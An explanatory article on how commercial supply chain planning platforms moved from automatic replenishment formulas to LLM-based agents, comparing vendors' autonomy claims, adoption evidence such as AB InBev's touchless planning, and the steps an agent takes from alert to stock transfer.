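# Autonomous and Agentic AI in Commercial Supply Chain Planning Platforms

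## What planning software does and how it came to act

Supply chain planning platforms are commercial software that forecasts demand and calculates what a company should buy, make, store and ship. *Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning* (Qi, Yin et al., 2025) describes the task as finding the best use of production capacity, inventory, transport and labour to meet demand within a company's limits. The scale can be very large. JD.com, the Chinese online retailer that employs most of the research team, carries more than 10 million products of its own across thousands of warehouses and distribution centres.

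Traditionally, the platform calculates figures, and a planner, the employee responsible for a group of products, reviews them, changes some and approves the rest. Between 2023 and 2026, vendors began to sell agents, which are software that pursues a goal over several steps. Agents usually use a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text that can interpret instructions and call other software. Vendors market these agents as able to place orders, move stock and reroute freight with little human review.

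### From forecast to shipment

A retailer might buy washing powder from a manufacturer and keep it in a regional warehouse. The platform first forecasts sales from past sales and any other data the company supplies, such as the dates of promotions and holidays. It then combines the forecast with the lead time, the number of days between placing an order and receiving the goods, to get a stock target. If the warehouse is short of the target, the platform creates a planned order, which is a line in the plan with a product, a quantity and a date.

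Nobody has bought anything at this point, because planned orders "do not trigger any procurement themselves", according to *Conversion of Planned Orders*, a help page from the German business-software company SAP. A planned order for bought-in goods first becomes a purchase requisition, an internal request to buy. The plan treats the delivery as fixed only after the purchasing department turns the requisition into a purchase order. The manufacturer then ships the boxes, a transport management system tracks the truck, and a warehouse management system records their arrival. The next planning run starts from the new stock figure.

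A system of record is the software in which an order, stock movement or shipment becomes a commitment. For purchase orders, this is usually the enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, which also holds the company's accounts. Planning software cannot always change these commitments. SAP's planning product can propose moving stock between warehouses, but SAP's *Describing Deployment Planning and Reasoning behind Execution* notes that its planning runs cannot change a fixed transfer order, because the ERP system is the "master" of such orders.

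Planning software can turn a planned order into a real one without a person's involvement. Microsoft calls this step "firming". According to Microsoft's *Firm planned orders*, a planner can firm orders by hand, or the company can have the software firm every order that falls within a set number of days, or run a scheduled query that firms whatever matches its criteria. Approval beforehand is optional, according to Microsoft's *View, manage, and approve planned orders*. If nobody has touched a planned order, the next planning run deletes it and calculates a new one. Firming creates a real order, and Microsoft warns that careless use of the query method can create "massive numbers of unwanted purchase, transfer, and production orders". None of this requires AI, and any automatic link between a planning system and the system that handles real orders carries the risk of turning a bad plan into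 binding orders at scale.

### How much to order

Many replenishment systems decide quantities with some version of the order-up-to policy, also called a base-stock policy. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026), a paper on LLM agents for inventory control, gives the standard form: in each period the company orders whatever brings its inventory position back to a fixed target, and orders nothing if the position is already at or above it. In a simple version,

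target = mean daily demand × lead time + safety stock

order = target − inventory position (never less than zero)

The inventory position is stock on hand plus stock on order, minus customer orders that the company has accepted but not yet filled. *Large-Scale Inventory Optimization* (2022) uses this full definition; shorter ones leave out the unfilled orders.

Suppose customers buy 100 boxes of washing powder a day, the lead time is 5 days and the company keeps a safety stock of 150. The target is 100 × 5 + 150 = 650. The warehouse holds 300 boxes, another 200 are on their way and no customer is waiting, so the inventory position is 500 and the order is 650 − 500 = 150.

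The target covers the lead time because a box ordered today cannot reach a customer for five days, and until then the company can sell only what it holds and what is already on order. The calculation must therefore include stock on order. A program that counted only the 300 boxes on the shelf would order 350, and it would keep ordering too much each day until the first deliveries arrived. When the program counts both, its orders soon match sales. If customers buy 100 boxes the next day, the position falls from 650 to 550 and the company orders 100.

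Safety stock covers above-average demand. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) sets it as a multiple of the standard deviation of demand over the lead time, and derives the multiple from the cost of running out relative to the cost of holding too much. If demand over a five-day lead time is normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 91 boxes, a safety stock of 150 boxes is 1.645 standard deviations, enough to cover demand in about 95% of lead times. A company that loses little when it runs out would pick a smaller multiple.

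The simple formula also assumes that the company can order at any moment. If it orders only at intervals, the target has to cover the lead time plus one interval, as in *Online Order Fulfillment with Replenishment* (2026). With weekly orders, the washing powder would need 12 days of cover, or 1,350 boxes, not counting any extra safety stock for the longer wait. When each order has a fixed cost, companies often wait until the position falls below a lower limit, then order up to the target. *Deep Policy Iteration with Integer Programming for Inventory Management* (2021) credits Herbert Scarf's 1960 work with proving that such rules are optimal under certain conditions, including that the supplier never runs short.

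The arithmetic is old, and a planner can check it on paper, but its result is only as accurate as the numbers that go into it. If the record shows 300 boxes but thieves have taken 60 of them, the rule produces an order for 150 when the right order is 210.

### Automatic ordering before language models

Retailers automated this arithmetic well before LLMs existed. Tesco, the UK's largest grocer, introduced an automated store ordering system in the late 1990s and early 2000s. *Removing bullwhip from the Tesco supply chain* (Potter and Disney, 2010) reconstructs the system's rules from about twenty hours of interviews with its developers.

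Tesco's system took in sales from the tills, the stock in each store, lead times, safety stocks and orders already placed. It forecast demand from average sales over the past one, three and seven days, with weights that depended on the product. It gave more weight to the seven-day average for milk, which sells steadily, and to the latest day for ice lollies, whose sales depend on the weather. Orders it generated in the early hours of the morning were due in the store by six o'clock two days later. The system used an order-up-to policy for high-volume goods with a long shelf life, which brought in 65% of Tesco's sales value, and other rules for fresh food.

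People stayed involved, mostly by correcting the calculation's inputs. Category managers reviewed the forecasts every day and adjusted them for weather, holidays and promotions. A store manager in Cardiff could warn of a match at the national stadium, when beer and snacks would sell out. The system also checked for false stock records. If a product recorded as in stock stopped selling, the system estimated the lost sales, added them to the demand figures and sent the store manager a message to check. Planners call cases like this, which software sets aside for a person, exceptions. Potter and Disney describe no step at which anyone approved each order. The system also magnified swings in demand on their way to suppliers (the bullwhip effect) until Tesco changed the rule, which saved an estimated £28 million a year.

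Machine learning later replaced the moving averages at some companies. The German online retailer Otto used a system from Blue Yonder, then a start-up, that drew on 3 billion past transactions and 200 variables, including weather. Otto let it buy about 200,000 items a month from other brands with no human intervention, according to BusinessMirror's *One German company's gamble on artificial intelligence* (2017), a reprint from The Economist. Surplus stock fell by a fifth. The forecasting method was far more complex than Tesco's, but the system still had the narrow job of predicting sales and buying stock to match.

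### What language-model agents add

Conventional automation works when someone has prepared everything it needs. SAP's *Generating Purchase Orders Automatically* lists the conditions a requisition must meet to become a purchase order without a buyer, and a requisition that fails any of them waits. The product and supplier records must both carry a flag that permits this, the requisition must have a valid source of supply, and no field can be left for a person to fill in.

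Now suppose the washing-powder manufacturer emails to say that deliveries will take 15 days instead of 5. The ordering rule has no access to the email, so its lead-time field still contains a 5 and the target stays at 650. A planner who reads the message could change the field, which would raise the target to 1,650. But it might be better to borrow stock from another warehouse, or buy a rival brand for two weeks, than to order more from a late supplier.

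An LLM agent can in principle do this part of the planner's job. It can extract the new delivery time from the email, compare the possible responses, then enter a transfer in one system and book a truck in another. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis et al., 2026) draws the same contrast between LLM agents and the software agents that researchers have built for supply chains over several decades. Most of those software agents relied on handcrafted rules, structured data and fixed communication protocols, and struggled with situations their designers had not foreseen.

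In an example from Qi and colleagues, a user asks JD.com's agent for the computer department's November sales plan. The agent finds the department's written planning procedure, breaks the request into tasks, writes the database queries and analysis code for each, and revises the remaining tasks as results come in. It then proposes a sales target and leaves the decision to staff. After JD.com deployed the agent, planners spent about 40% less time each week processing and analysing data, and the in-stock rate rose by about 2–3%. These are comparisons with JD.com's earlier performance, with no control group, so other changes at the company may account for part of the gain.

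Some planning software sold as new does what older systems already did. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, predicted that by 2030 half of the supply chain software that spans several business functions would use agents to execute decisions autonomously. Its example was a procurement agent that buys supplies based on stock levels, projected demand and market conditions. Tesco's system did the same 25 years earlier, except that it did not consider market conditions. An LLM makes a difference when the information is messy or the right action is not obvious in advance, but in much of replenishment the information is orderly and the right action is clear.

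### Four levels of autonomy

"Autonomous" can therefore describe a formula from the 1990s or an agent that reads email. How the software reaches a decision is a separate question from what a person must do before the decision takes effect. Scales for the second question are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. A later ten-step version appears in *Automation* (2003), part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's standard for designing equipment around its human users. Four of its steps fit supply chain planning well.

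| Level | What happens to the order for 150 boxes | If the planner does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The software recommends | It displays the quantity; the planner enters the order | No order |
| 2. It acts after approval | It prepares the order and sends it once the planner agrees | No order |
| 3. It acts unless vetoed | It announces the order and sends it after a set time | The order goes out |
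| 4. It acts and reports | It sends the order, then informs the planner | The order has already gone out |

When vendors say a human is in the loop, they usually mean level 2. The largest step is from level 2 to level 3. If the planner is busy or absent, orders are delayed at level 2 and below, but at level 3 and above they all go through, including the wrong ones.

Each decision a platform handles has its own level of autonomy. The same platform can reorder washing powder at level 4 but only make recommendations when the company has to choose a new supplier. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. A very capable agent may have to consult its user before each action, while a simple one can run unattended on a simple task. In a simulated supply chain, Trumpler and colleagues found only a weak link between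 the ordering agents' autonomy and each company's costs. More autonomy helped the simulated companies furthest from the customer and harmed those closest to it.

Companies can also move up the scale without installing anything. Amazon's "hands off the wheel" initiative shifted forecasting, ordering and price negotiation to algorithms, according to people familiar with it cited in *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (Los Angeles Times, 2018). At first managers could easily override the software, for instance when a brand told them about a coming advertising campaign. Later they had to justify each override and became reluctant to try, although their formal powers were much the same as before.

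Whether that matters depends on how useful the overrides were. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, a study of 19,417 product-store combinations at a supermarket chain, offers some evidence from level 1. Store managers regularly moved recommended orders from busy days to quieter ones. The results suggest that this improved on the system, which ignored the work of handling goods in the store. The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' changes and balanced the workload better than the managers had. This evidence suggests that planners add something and that software can learn some of it, provided that the company has first let planners make changes and recorded them.

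The FAA guidance advises designers to stop at recommendation for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, and to reserve high levels of automation for tasks with little of either. Reordering washing powder involves relatively little uncertainty or risk. Finding a new supplier after a factory fire involves more of both, and it is the kind of work where an LLM agent has the most to offer over a formula. It is therefore harder to determine what changes when agents move up the four levels than it was for Tesco's ordering rules, which a category manager could check with a calculator.

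## What the vendors sell and what customers have switched on

Five large vendors of planning software (Blue Yonder, SAP, Oracle, Kinaxis and o9) now sell agents. The autonomy they advertise ranges from recommendations that a planner must act on (level 1) to actions that a planner hears about only afterwards (level 4). Announcements alone are poor evidence of how much autonomy is in use, because a vendor can announce an agent months before anyone can buy it, and a customer can have one for years without letting it place an order.

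### From assistants to agents

The first LLM products for planners answered questions. SAP introduced its assistant, Joule, in 2023. Kinaxis, a Canadian company, followed in June 2024 with an assistant inside Maestro, the new version of its planning platform. In an example from the launch (Kinaxis, 2024), a celebrity endorses a new electric car, demand soars, and the carmaker asks how to avoid running out of components. The assistant responds with guidance based on good industry practice, but the carmaker still has to find and order the parts itself.

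During 2025 the vendors began to talk about agents, at first in a role similar to a copilot's. In its guide to releases for the second half of that year, SAP still described Joule as a copilot. It also announced a procurement agent, planned for early 2026, that would compare suppliers' bids and highlight trade-offs that buyers often miss.

o9, a vendor from Dallas, demonstrated its agents to customers in Amsterdam in June 2025. In the demonstration, a finance chief notices that excess inventory has jumped by $300 million. An agent finds the products responsible and traces the excess to several causes, including planners' changes to the forecast and bulk purchases based on outdated prices. It then lists corrective actions and who should carry them out. o9 (2025) described agents it had piloted as able to "recommend actions autonomously".

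That is a lot more work than answering a question, and it could save an analyst weeks. But the agents do only the analysis "autonomously". The excess stock stays where it is unless the finance chief acts, just as it would with an assistant, so these agents are at level 1.

### What each vendor released

Kinaxis launched Maestro Agents in 2025 and made them available to its customers immediately. According to Kinaxis, the agents analyse live data, flag problems and recommend what to do next, taking account of supplier capacity, stock and customer priorities. In early 2026 the company added Agent Studio, which lets customers build their own agents without writing code. These agents can also start automated workflows, so a customer could link a recommendation directly to an action. Kinaxis's own examples are more cautious. One agent looks for chances to win extra orders and suggests better forecasting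 methods. Another works out how delays in demand affect production and distribution, so that planners can respond. Kinaxis planned to add agents that coordinate other agents later in 2026.

o9 moved several AI pilots into normal use during 2025, by its own account. In March 2026 o9 (2026) launched APEX, which combines its planning software with agents that look for risks, compare possible plans and learn from past results. The company also reported more than 130 "go-lives" in 2025. These were deployments of its planning software in general, which a customer can run without any agents, so the number does not show how many companies use them.

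On 9 April, Oracle (2026) released 12 "agentic applications" for finance and supply chain work. Each is a team of agents for one area, such as warehouses, freight or negotiations with suppliers. Oracle says they can "make and execute decisions within business processes", but its descriptions of individual products are more modest. The warehouse application points out problems and recommends solutions, and the logistics application identifies urgent issues and ranks possible actions.

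Four more applications followed on 29 June. One helps planners prevent and resolve stockouts, and another adjusts kanban replenishment, a method in which an empty bin triggers a refill. Oracle (2026) also introduced an agent that analyses why a company is missing its service targets and recommends changes to safety stock. For example, if a planner accepts a recommendation to raise the safety stock of washing powder from 150 boxes to 200, the order-up-to target rises from 650 to 700, and the company carries 50 more boxes until somebody changes the setting.

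SAP made the largest announcement, at its Sapphire conference in May 2026. SAP (2026) presented more than 60 supply chain agents and six assistants that coordinate agents in areas such as manufacturing, logistics and planning. SAP planned to release them in stages, and in its guide to the conference, SAP (2026) scheduled the manufacturing assistant for the second quarter of the year and the logistics assistant for the third. The planning assistant, which helps planners handle exceptions and identify what is driving inventory, was due in the fourth quarter, as was the assistant that works with suppliers and freight companies.

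By October SAP sounded more confident. Its chief executive, Christian Klein, declared in a press release that "The Autonomous Enterprise has arrived" (SAP, 2026). In the same release, the head of procurement at the drug company Novartis said that his company had recently launched a pilot of SAP's sourcing assistant. SAP had scheduled the assistant for general availability in June, so one of its showcase customers was still trying it out months after it was due to go on general sale.

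SAP's later announcements were mostly about the technology underlying its agents. Klein said that SAP was rolling out Joule Work, the interface through which employees give agents instructions, to all customers that month (Taylor, *SAP Showcases the Autonomous Enterprise in Action*, 2026). At the end of October, SAP's technology chief, Philipp Herzig, announced that the whole platform for building and running agents was generally available (Tredger, *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule to drive agentic AI*, 2026), though this does not mean that every agent planned for it is finished. On 1 December, SAP's Japanese subsidiary began to offer standard agents for core business tasks (クラウド Watch, *SAPジャパン、自律型エンタープライズ向けAI基盤を強化*, 2026).

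Blue Yonder sells five main agents, for warehouses, logistics, inventory, store shelves and the wider supply network. A June 2026 update let customers type an instruction to change how they split purchases between suppliers, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Blue Yonder unveils new AI tools for supply chains*. New transport features monitored loads and issued weather-related alerts. Customers could also test a beta version of an agent that decides where to fill customer orders from. The same update included a mobile app in which planners review each day's store orders and confirm the quantities.

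In November Blue Yonder launched an order management product with agents for fulfilment and customer service. The agents identify orders at risk and explain the trade-offs between possible responses. Staff then decide, within the rules and permissions their company sets (Sugue, 2026, *Blue Yonder launches AI-native order management tool*).

### The promises side by side

None of the five vendors uses the four levels, but their wording implies a position on the scale.

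| Vendor | What it promises | Level implied | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Yonder | Agents resolve disruptions "without human-in-the-loop latency" | 4 | On sale; one newer agent in beta in June 2026 |
| Oracle | Agents "autonomously progress routine work within established guardrails" | 4 for routine work, 1 or 2 for the rest | 16 finance and supply chain applications available by June 2026 |
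| SAP | Agents take "guided action" while people stay "firmly in control" | 2, perhaps 4 for some routine steps | Platform available; agents released in stages through 2026 |
| Kinaxis | Agents "plan with you, not for you" | 1 or 2 | Available since 2025 |
| o9 | Customers "progressively automate well-governed decisions" | 1 at first, higher for each decision automated | Some agents in normal use since 2025 |

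Blue Yonder makes the boldest of the five promises in *Enterprise Agentic AI for Supply Chain*, an undated product page. The company says its agents act rather than just recommend, and describes their actions as "logged and reversible". A planner who reads about an action in a log is at level 4. The ability to reverse an action afterwards is useful, but it is different from a veto beforehand, and a stock reservation is much easier to undo than a truck's departure.

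Blue Yonder also says that its agents act in the systems of record for warehouse, transport and order management. It does not mention the ERP system, which usually holds purchase orders. It therefore seems to be promising agents that mainly move and allocate goods a company already owns or has on order, and are less involved in buying more.

Elsewhere Blue Yonder describes something much closer to level 1. According to Chinese text further down the same page, the agents guide warehouse teams and send proposed solutions to planners' phones. The November order management product leaves decisions to staff. The company's executives, however, say that autonomy is growing. *Supply chain operations turns agentic* (Hof, 2026) quotes Chris Burchett, Blue Yonder's head of generative AI, as saying that the agents had progressed from monitoring to "more autonomous actions". His example was a warehouse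 without enough stock to fill every order, where an agent could decide what to do first and then do it.

In August Duncan Angove, then Blue Yonder's chief executive, described customers' staff as setting objectives and guardrails and managing agents. Wilson (2026) also reported in *Supply chain agents replace apps as Blue Yonder rethinks work* that agents were moving from pilots into production. Both articles came from a Blue Yonder-branded interview series, so they are better evidence of the company's plans than of its customers' practice. In November Mills (2026) reported in *Newsweek webinar* that Blue Yonder was still developing specialised models for warehouse shortages like the one in Burchett's example, although an agent could use a general-purpose model in the meantime.

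SAP's phrase is the hardest to match to a level, because a manager who approves every order is in control, but so, arguably, is one who sets a spending limit and reads a weekly report. SAP leaves strategy, oversight and "the decisions that require judgement" to people, and expects agents to work without manual intervention "at every step". That would allow level 4 for anything a customer considers routine.

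In its April release, Oracle said its agents would refer decisions to people where human judgement "materially changes the outcome". In its June release, it said they would do so "where desired, such as when human judgment can materially change the outcome", which makes it clearer that the customer chooses. Kinaxis wrote in the text of its announcement that its agents plan with you, "not for you", but under the headline it wrote "not just for you", which leaves room for agents that do both.

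An agent's level of autonomy in practice depends on guardrail settings that customers rarely publish. Suppose a company whose typical order is worth $5,000 lets an agent place any order under $500 and sends the rest to a planner. Nearly all its orders are then at level 2. If the company raises the limit to $50,000, nearly all of them move to level 4, although the software and the vendor's description stay the same.

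### Agent washing

In May 2026 Gartner (2026) warned buyers of planning software about agent washing, which means selling conventional automation or a chat assistant as an agent. Gartner analyst Jan Snoeckx told a conference in Barcelona that most agentic features then on sale made software easier to use by interpreting questions, making recommendations and holding conversations, but did not fundamentally change how companies made decisions or how good those decisions were.

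Gartner counted planning as truly autonomous only if the software generated plans, selected the best one and carried it out, all without human intervention. Most products did not automate the whole process, and Gartner thought any vendor claiming to offer truly autonomous planning before 2027 was overstating what was possible.

Planning software has generated plans automatically for decades, and automatic execution is also old, at least for routine orders like Tesco's. The main obstacle to automation is choosing between plans, because when a company has too little stock, every option disappoints somebody. The company might have to choose between paying for air freight and letting down a small customer to protect a large one.

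Four of the five vendors leave at least some decisions about trade-offs to people. The agents from Kinaxis and o9 compare options and recommend one. Oracle's agents refer trade-offs to staff when human judgement matters, and SAP expects its customers' teams to spend more time managing trade-offs. Only Blue Yonder describes agents that decide on trade-offs themselves and then act, so its claim comes closest to the kind Gartner warned about. However, Gartner did not name any vendor, and Blue Yonder's claim is about resolving disruptions, which is narrower than planning an entire supply chain.

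Gartner suggested that buyers check whether an agent can reorder its objectives, negotiate trade-offs or change how it executes a plan, since many current products cannot. It recommended agents for uses they were ready for, such as touchless forecasting for products with stable sales and automatic changes to replenishment settings. In touchless planning, the software's output takes effect without a planner changing or approving it. Gartner advised against using agents before 2027 for negotiations between companies, cost trade-offs that shift or ethical judgements.

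Companies least need an LLM for the recommended uses, like Tesco's milk forecasts. A company that buys relabelled automation may still get a good product that is easier to check than an agent. But it may pay more than the automation is worth or, as Gartner warned, commit for years to a system that cannot do what the vendor promised.

A genuine agent may still be unfinished. After SAP's May conference, the research firm Forrester reviewed the company's whole range, including its supply chain agents. Forrester's *SAP Sapphire 2026* (2026) reported that most of the 224 agents and 51 assistants were a mixture of generally available products, versions for early adopters and previews. Forrester found the overall vision credible but concluded that "the execution is partial". It also cautioned that SAP's earlier release dates for Joule Work were for features ready to demonstrate, not necessarily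 ones the largest companies could rely on. The review describes SAP's range as of May, and SAP has released more since then.

### How many companies use agents

Gartner (2026) estimated in April that 5% of the enterprises using supply chain management software had adopted agentic features in 2025. This is the most direct figure for adoption across the industry, but it predates the releases by Oracle and SAP in 2026. It also covers all supply chain software, including warehouse and transport products, so it is weak evidence about planning in particular. It counts agentic features at any level of autonomy, so the 5% could include companies whose agents only make recommendations.

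Other evidence suggests that use was at an early stage. In November 2025 Gartner (2025) placed agentic AI at the very beginning of its "hype cycle" for planning technology, a chart of how new technologies pass from early excitement through disappointment to ordinary use. Autonomous planning in general, which does not require an LLM, was further along. The obstacles to it included users' inability to see how the algorithms worked and their distrust of the output. Mitchell reported that among the nearly 700 supply chain professionals Blue Yonder surveyed for its 2026 report, the most widely adopted new technology was the unified data platform. Companies need something like this before agents can work across departments, so many may still have been preparing to use agents.

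SAP is also letting customers run Joule agents for free until the end of 2026, and had not disclosed the later price when Forrester wrote its review. A count of companies using the agents in 2026 would therefore include some that were trying them because they were free. The number still using them in 2027 will be more informative.

Kinaxis has published a few results from individual customers. John Finnigan, a planning manager at the contract electronics manufacturer Jabil, said the agents were already helping his team work with customers and other manufacturers. He said the team was reaching decisions faster "with human-in-the-loop safeguards", which suggests level 2 at most. This is one manager's opinion in the vendor's own press release, with no figure or baseline. It is still a useful example of a named company that had switched the agents on and kept people in charge of the decisions.

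Kinaxis reports figures for two unnamed customers, comparing each with its earlier way of working. A large drug company cut the steps for finding inventory risks from 40 clicks to 4, and its planners became up to ten times as productive. A large electronics manufacturer saved its planners more than 30 hours a month on reports. The tenfold gain matches the fall in clicks, so it may describe how quickly planners found a problem. Neither figure measures whether planners made better decisions.

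### AB InBev and the 90% figure

In June 2025, o9 claimed that teams in the advanced markets of AB InBev, the brewer of Budweiser and Stella Artois, ran 90% of planning processes without manual intervention. The figure appears to come from AB InBev itself. According to a Korean-language account from o9, Michael Kress, AB InBev's head of supply chain planning, told an industry conference that touchless operation had passed 90% in major markets.

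Other figures from the same two companies are lower, and they tend to fall as they cover more of the business. o9's *Featured Value Creation Case Study* reports that 85% of demand plans in the United States were touchless. o9's *How AB InBev Is Building a Touchless Planning Organization* gives figures from a later interview with Kress, who put some markets at 80–90% for forecasting and several above 70% or 80% for supply planning (deciding what to produce and where to send it). o9's *AB InBev's Touchless Planning Journey* gives nearly 70% for the global network. The 90% figure may well be accurate for the best markets, but it does not describe the whole company.

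A touchless rate is the share of plans that people did not change. o9's case study defines touchless planning more loosely, as needing "minimal human intervention". The rate also covers only plans, not the orders that follow from them. If nobody changes the forecast for Budweiser in Ohio, someone may still approve the resulting production run or purchase of cans. The rate therefore does not place AB InBev at level 4 for buying, producing or shipping.

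Planners are still at work. When AB InBev was using the software in eight countries, 700 planners spent a total of 10,000 hours a month on it, or about 14 hours each. Kress says they now have more time for promotions, new products and items with volatile sales.

LLM agents had little to do with this. AB InBev chose o9 in 2019 and began using its software in Canada in 2020. Kress attributes the high touchless rates to better input data, rules that captured what planners knew, and trust in the optimisation engine, the part of the software that calculates the best plan mathematically. At the time of the interview, the company was still piloting AI to answer planners' questions and explain the engine's decisions. The case study described agents that suggest improvements to a plan as "still emerging". One of the best-known examples of autonomous planning is therefore evidence for conventional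 software, introduced gradually over six years.

To decide what to automate, AB InBev checks whether planners' changes to past forecasts helped. For example, if the software forecast sales of 1,000 cases, a planner raised this to 1,200 and customers bought 1,020, the change increased the error from 20 cases to 180. If changes to the forecasts for a group of products repeatedly make no difference or do harm, AB InBev considers making that group touchless.

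This is a much better reason to remove planners than a general belief in automation. It works well for forecasts because the company can compare both numbers with actual sales. Supply plans are harder to check because the company carries out only one of them and must estimate what the other would have cost.

Treating the touchless rate as a target, as AB InBev does, also carries a risk. The rate rises whenever planners stop making changes, including helpful ones, and pressure from management can discourage helpful and unhelpful changes alike, as it did at Amazon. AB InBev's checks on past forecasts offer some protection, provided the company also looks for cases where a planner should have stepped in but did not.

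The case study reports that AB InBev's inventory fell by 20%, forecast accuracy rose by more than 11 percentage points to 87%, and service levels in the United States reached 99.5%. The later interview gives the fall in inventory as nearly 25%. AB InBev supplied these figures, and o9, which sells the software, published them. The figures compare the company only with its own past, over a period that included the pandemic, heavy investment in training and a redesign of its planning processes. The software probably contributed a good deal, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how much, and the contribution of touchless planning alone is even less certain.

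### Forecasts for 2030 and 2031

Gartner predicts that 60% of enterprises with supply chain management software will have adopted agentic features by 2030, up from 5% in 2025. It expects annual spending on software with these features to rise from less than $2 billion to $53 billion over the same period, nearly doubling every year.

The spending forecast is a poor measure of autonomy because it covers software with assistants and simple agents as well as advanced ones. Gartner says assistants are becoming mandatory when companies choose supply chain software, so much of the growth could come from customers who replace an old system and receive agents as part of the package. Gartner also expects deployment to lag behind availability. It says that companies need better data, different ways of managing operations, staff who are ready to work with AI and closer links with their trading partners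 before they can use agents at scale.

Forecasting is one of the easiest planning tasks to automate, because a forecast commits a company to nothing until a person or another program acts on it. Even so, adoption can take a long time. Gartner (2025) predicted in September that 70% of large organisations would use AI to forecast demand by 2030, but noted that adoption of touchless forecasting was still limited.

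Gartner (2026) makes the boldest prediction, that by 2031 companies will resolve 60% of supply chain disruptions without human intervention. But because the technology is immature and data is missing, it advises companies to fully automate only low-risk decisions for now and to use AI to support human judgement when the stakes are higher. It also recommends that they invest in data and governance, and plan for rapid human intervention when failures occur.

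The prediction counts all disruptions equally, and late trucks and small shortages are far more common than factory fires. A company could easily reach 60% by letting software handle all the minor problems, while people still made every decision that could cost it a lot of money.

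## How an agent turns a signal into an action

In *Davos Insights*, Ashwin Rao, who leads AI at o9, uses an example to explain how o9's agents work. A company plans to end the month with 4.2 weeks of supply of a product group in its western region and a 98% service level. Instead, one distribution centre (DC1) ends up with 6.8 weeks of supply, another (DC3) runs out, and service falls to 93%.

Suppose the product is washing powder, the plan was to hold 4.2 weeks of stock at each centre, and each centre ships 100 boxes a day, or 700 a week. DC1 then holds 4,760 boxes, 1,820 more than the planned 2,940, while DC3 holds none.

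### Five parts and nine steps

Rao divides an agent into five components. The LLM interprets language and proposes steps. Context construction selects the data, rules and history that the LLM receives. Tools let the agent query databases, run calculations and start workflows. A control loop plans the steps, revises them as results come in and determines when to stop. The safety and evaluation component covers permissions, budgets, approvals, records and monitoring.

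With these parts, an agent can take the washing powder case from an alert to a truck in nine steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Planned and actual stock | An open case |
| Gathering data | The case | Stock, orders, forecasts and the current plan |
| Framing | The case and the data | A precise problem, with products, places, dates, goals and limits |
| Calculation | The problem | Options with quantities and costs |
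| Choice | The options | One proposed action |
| Permission check | The proposal and the company's rules | A go-ahead, a request for approval or a refusal |
| Writing | The permitted action | A transfer order in the system of record |
| Logging | Everything so far | A record of the decision |
| Learning | The record and the eventual result | A new note, setting or rule |

### From the alert to a precise problem

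The trigger doesn't require AI, because software can compare planned stock with actual stock and open a case when the gap exceeds a threshold. But it has to check each distribution centre separately. If DC1 and DC3 were the only two centres and the software checked only the regional total, it would find 3.4 weeks of supply against a plan of 4.2. That would look like a shortage and suggest buying more washing powder, even though DC1 has 1,820 boxes too many. If the software does check each centre, it might still open separate cases for the excess and the shortage, so that one agent discounts the powder at DC1 while another orders more for DC3.

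Next, the agent gathers data. For example, Qi and colleagues show JD.com's agent adding up monthly sales, page views and customers over the past two years to plan the computer department's sales. A query can run without errors and still return the wrong data. Companies often keep several versions of a plan, and if the agent picks a draft in which DC1 was stocking up for a promotion, 6.8 weeks looks about right. The data can also be stale. If the stock count dates from last night and a truck took 600 boxes from DC1 this morning, the agent will count 600 boxes that are no longer there. Qi and colleagues warn that data from ERP, warehouse, transport and outside logistics systems often arrives late or with values missing.

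Inventory records are sometimes wrong. In one simulation from *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, based on sales of an H&M top, a conventional ordering formula set the order at zero because 936 units were recorded as in transit. The LLM identified several shipments as long overdue, treated them as lost, cut the figure to 390 and ordered 210 more units. A formula can make this correction only if someone has written a rule for lost shipments.

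Framing turns the case into something a computer can solve. A manager might type, "Clear the excess at DC1 without hurting service." The LLM has to work out which products, dates and plan version this refers to, and which customers' service matters. If it assumes the manager means only DC1's customers, the agent might sell the excess at a discount and leave DC3 empty.

*Ask, Clarify, Optimize* describes an agent that fills in a table of 12 parameters, including the lead time, the cost of holding stock and whether customers wait or go elsewhere when a product runs out. Every entry starts as "undefined", and the agent asks questions until it has filled them all. It also queries any answer that contradicts an earlier one. The table addresses the tendency of LLMs to forget limits and invent missing values in long conversations. It offers less protection against an answer that is consistent but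 wrong, such as a lead time of 5 days when the supplier has just told somebody else that it will be 15.

### From the options to the order

The framed problem goes to an optimiser, or solver, which searches for the best plan within the limits. Moving 1,820 boxes would bring DC1 down to its planned 4.2 weeks of stock and DC3 up to 2.6 weeks. Moving 2,380 would give both centres 3.4 weeks. The optimiser compares such options by weighing transport costs against the sales the company would lose at each centre.

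Sometimes no plan satisfies every limit. *OptiRepair* (2026) uses LLM agents to diagnose and repair models with this problem. In a sample response, an agent finds that a capacity of 20 units conflicts with demand of 45, and raises the capacity to 50. This is a sensible repair if the 20 was a typing error. But if DC3's loading dock really can take only 20 pallets a day, the agent has produced a plan that the dock can't carry out. *OptiRepair* then checks whether the plan makes operational sense, for instance whether orders are smooth and costs consistent. These checks can expose a strange plan, but they cannot establish the dock's actual capacity.

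The agent must then choose an action, and the best choice depends on the cause of the problem. Rao's options include moving stock, redirecting supplies already in transit, changing the replenishment settings and changing a promotion. If a faulty allocation rule sends too much powder to DC1 every week, a transfer will help only once because the excess will return. If DC3 ran out because of a promotion that has now ended, the transferred boxes may arrive after demand has fallen. The control loop lets the agent gather more data until it has a likely cause.

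In *The Neurosymbolic Imperative for Enterprise AI*, Rao describes three errors made by agents that rely heavily on an LLM: inventing a product code, recommending a quantity below a contractual minimum order, and mistaking a correlation for a cause. Rao is promoting a different design, but the errors are plausible. Software can easily catch the first two by looking up the code and the minimum. A wrong cause is much harder to detect, because the resulting stock transfer can still be valid.

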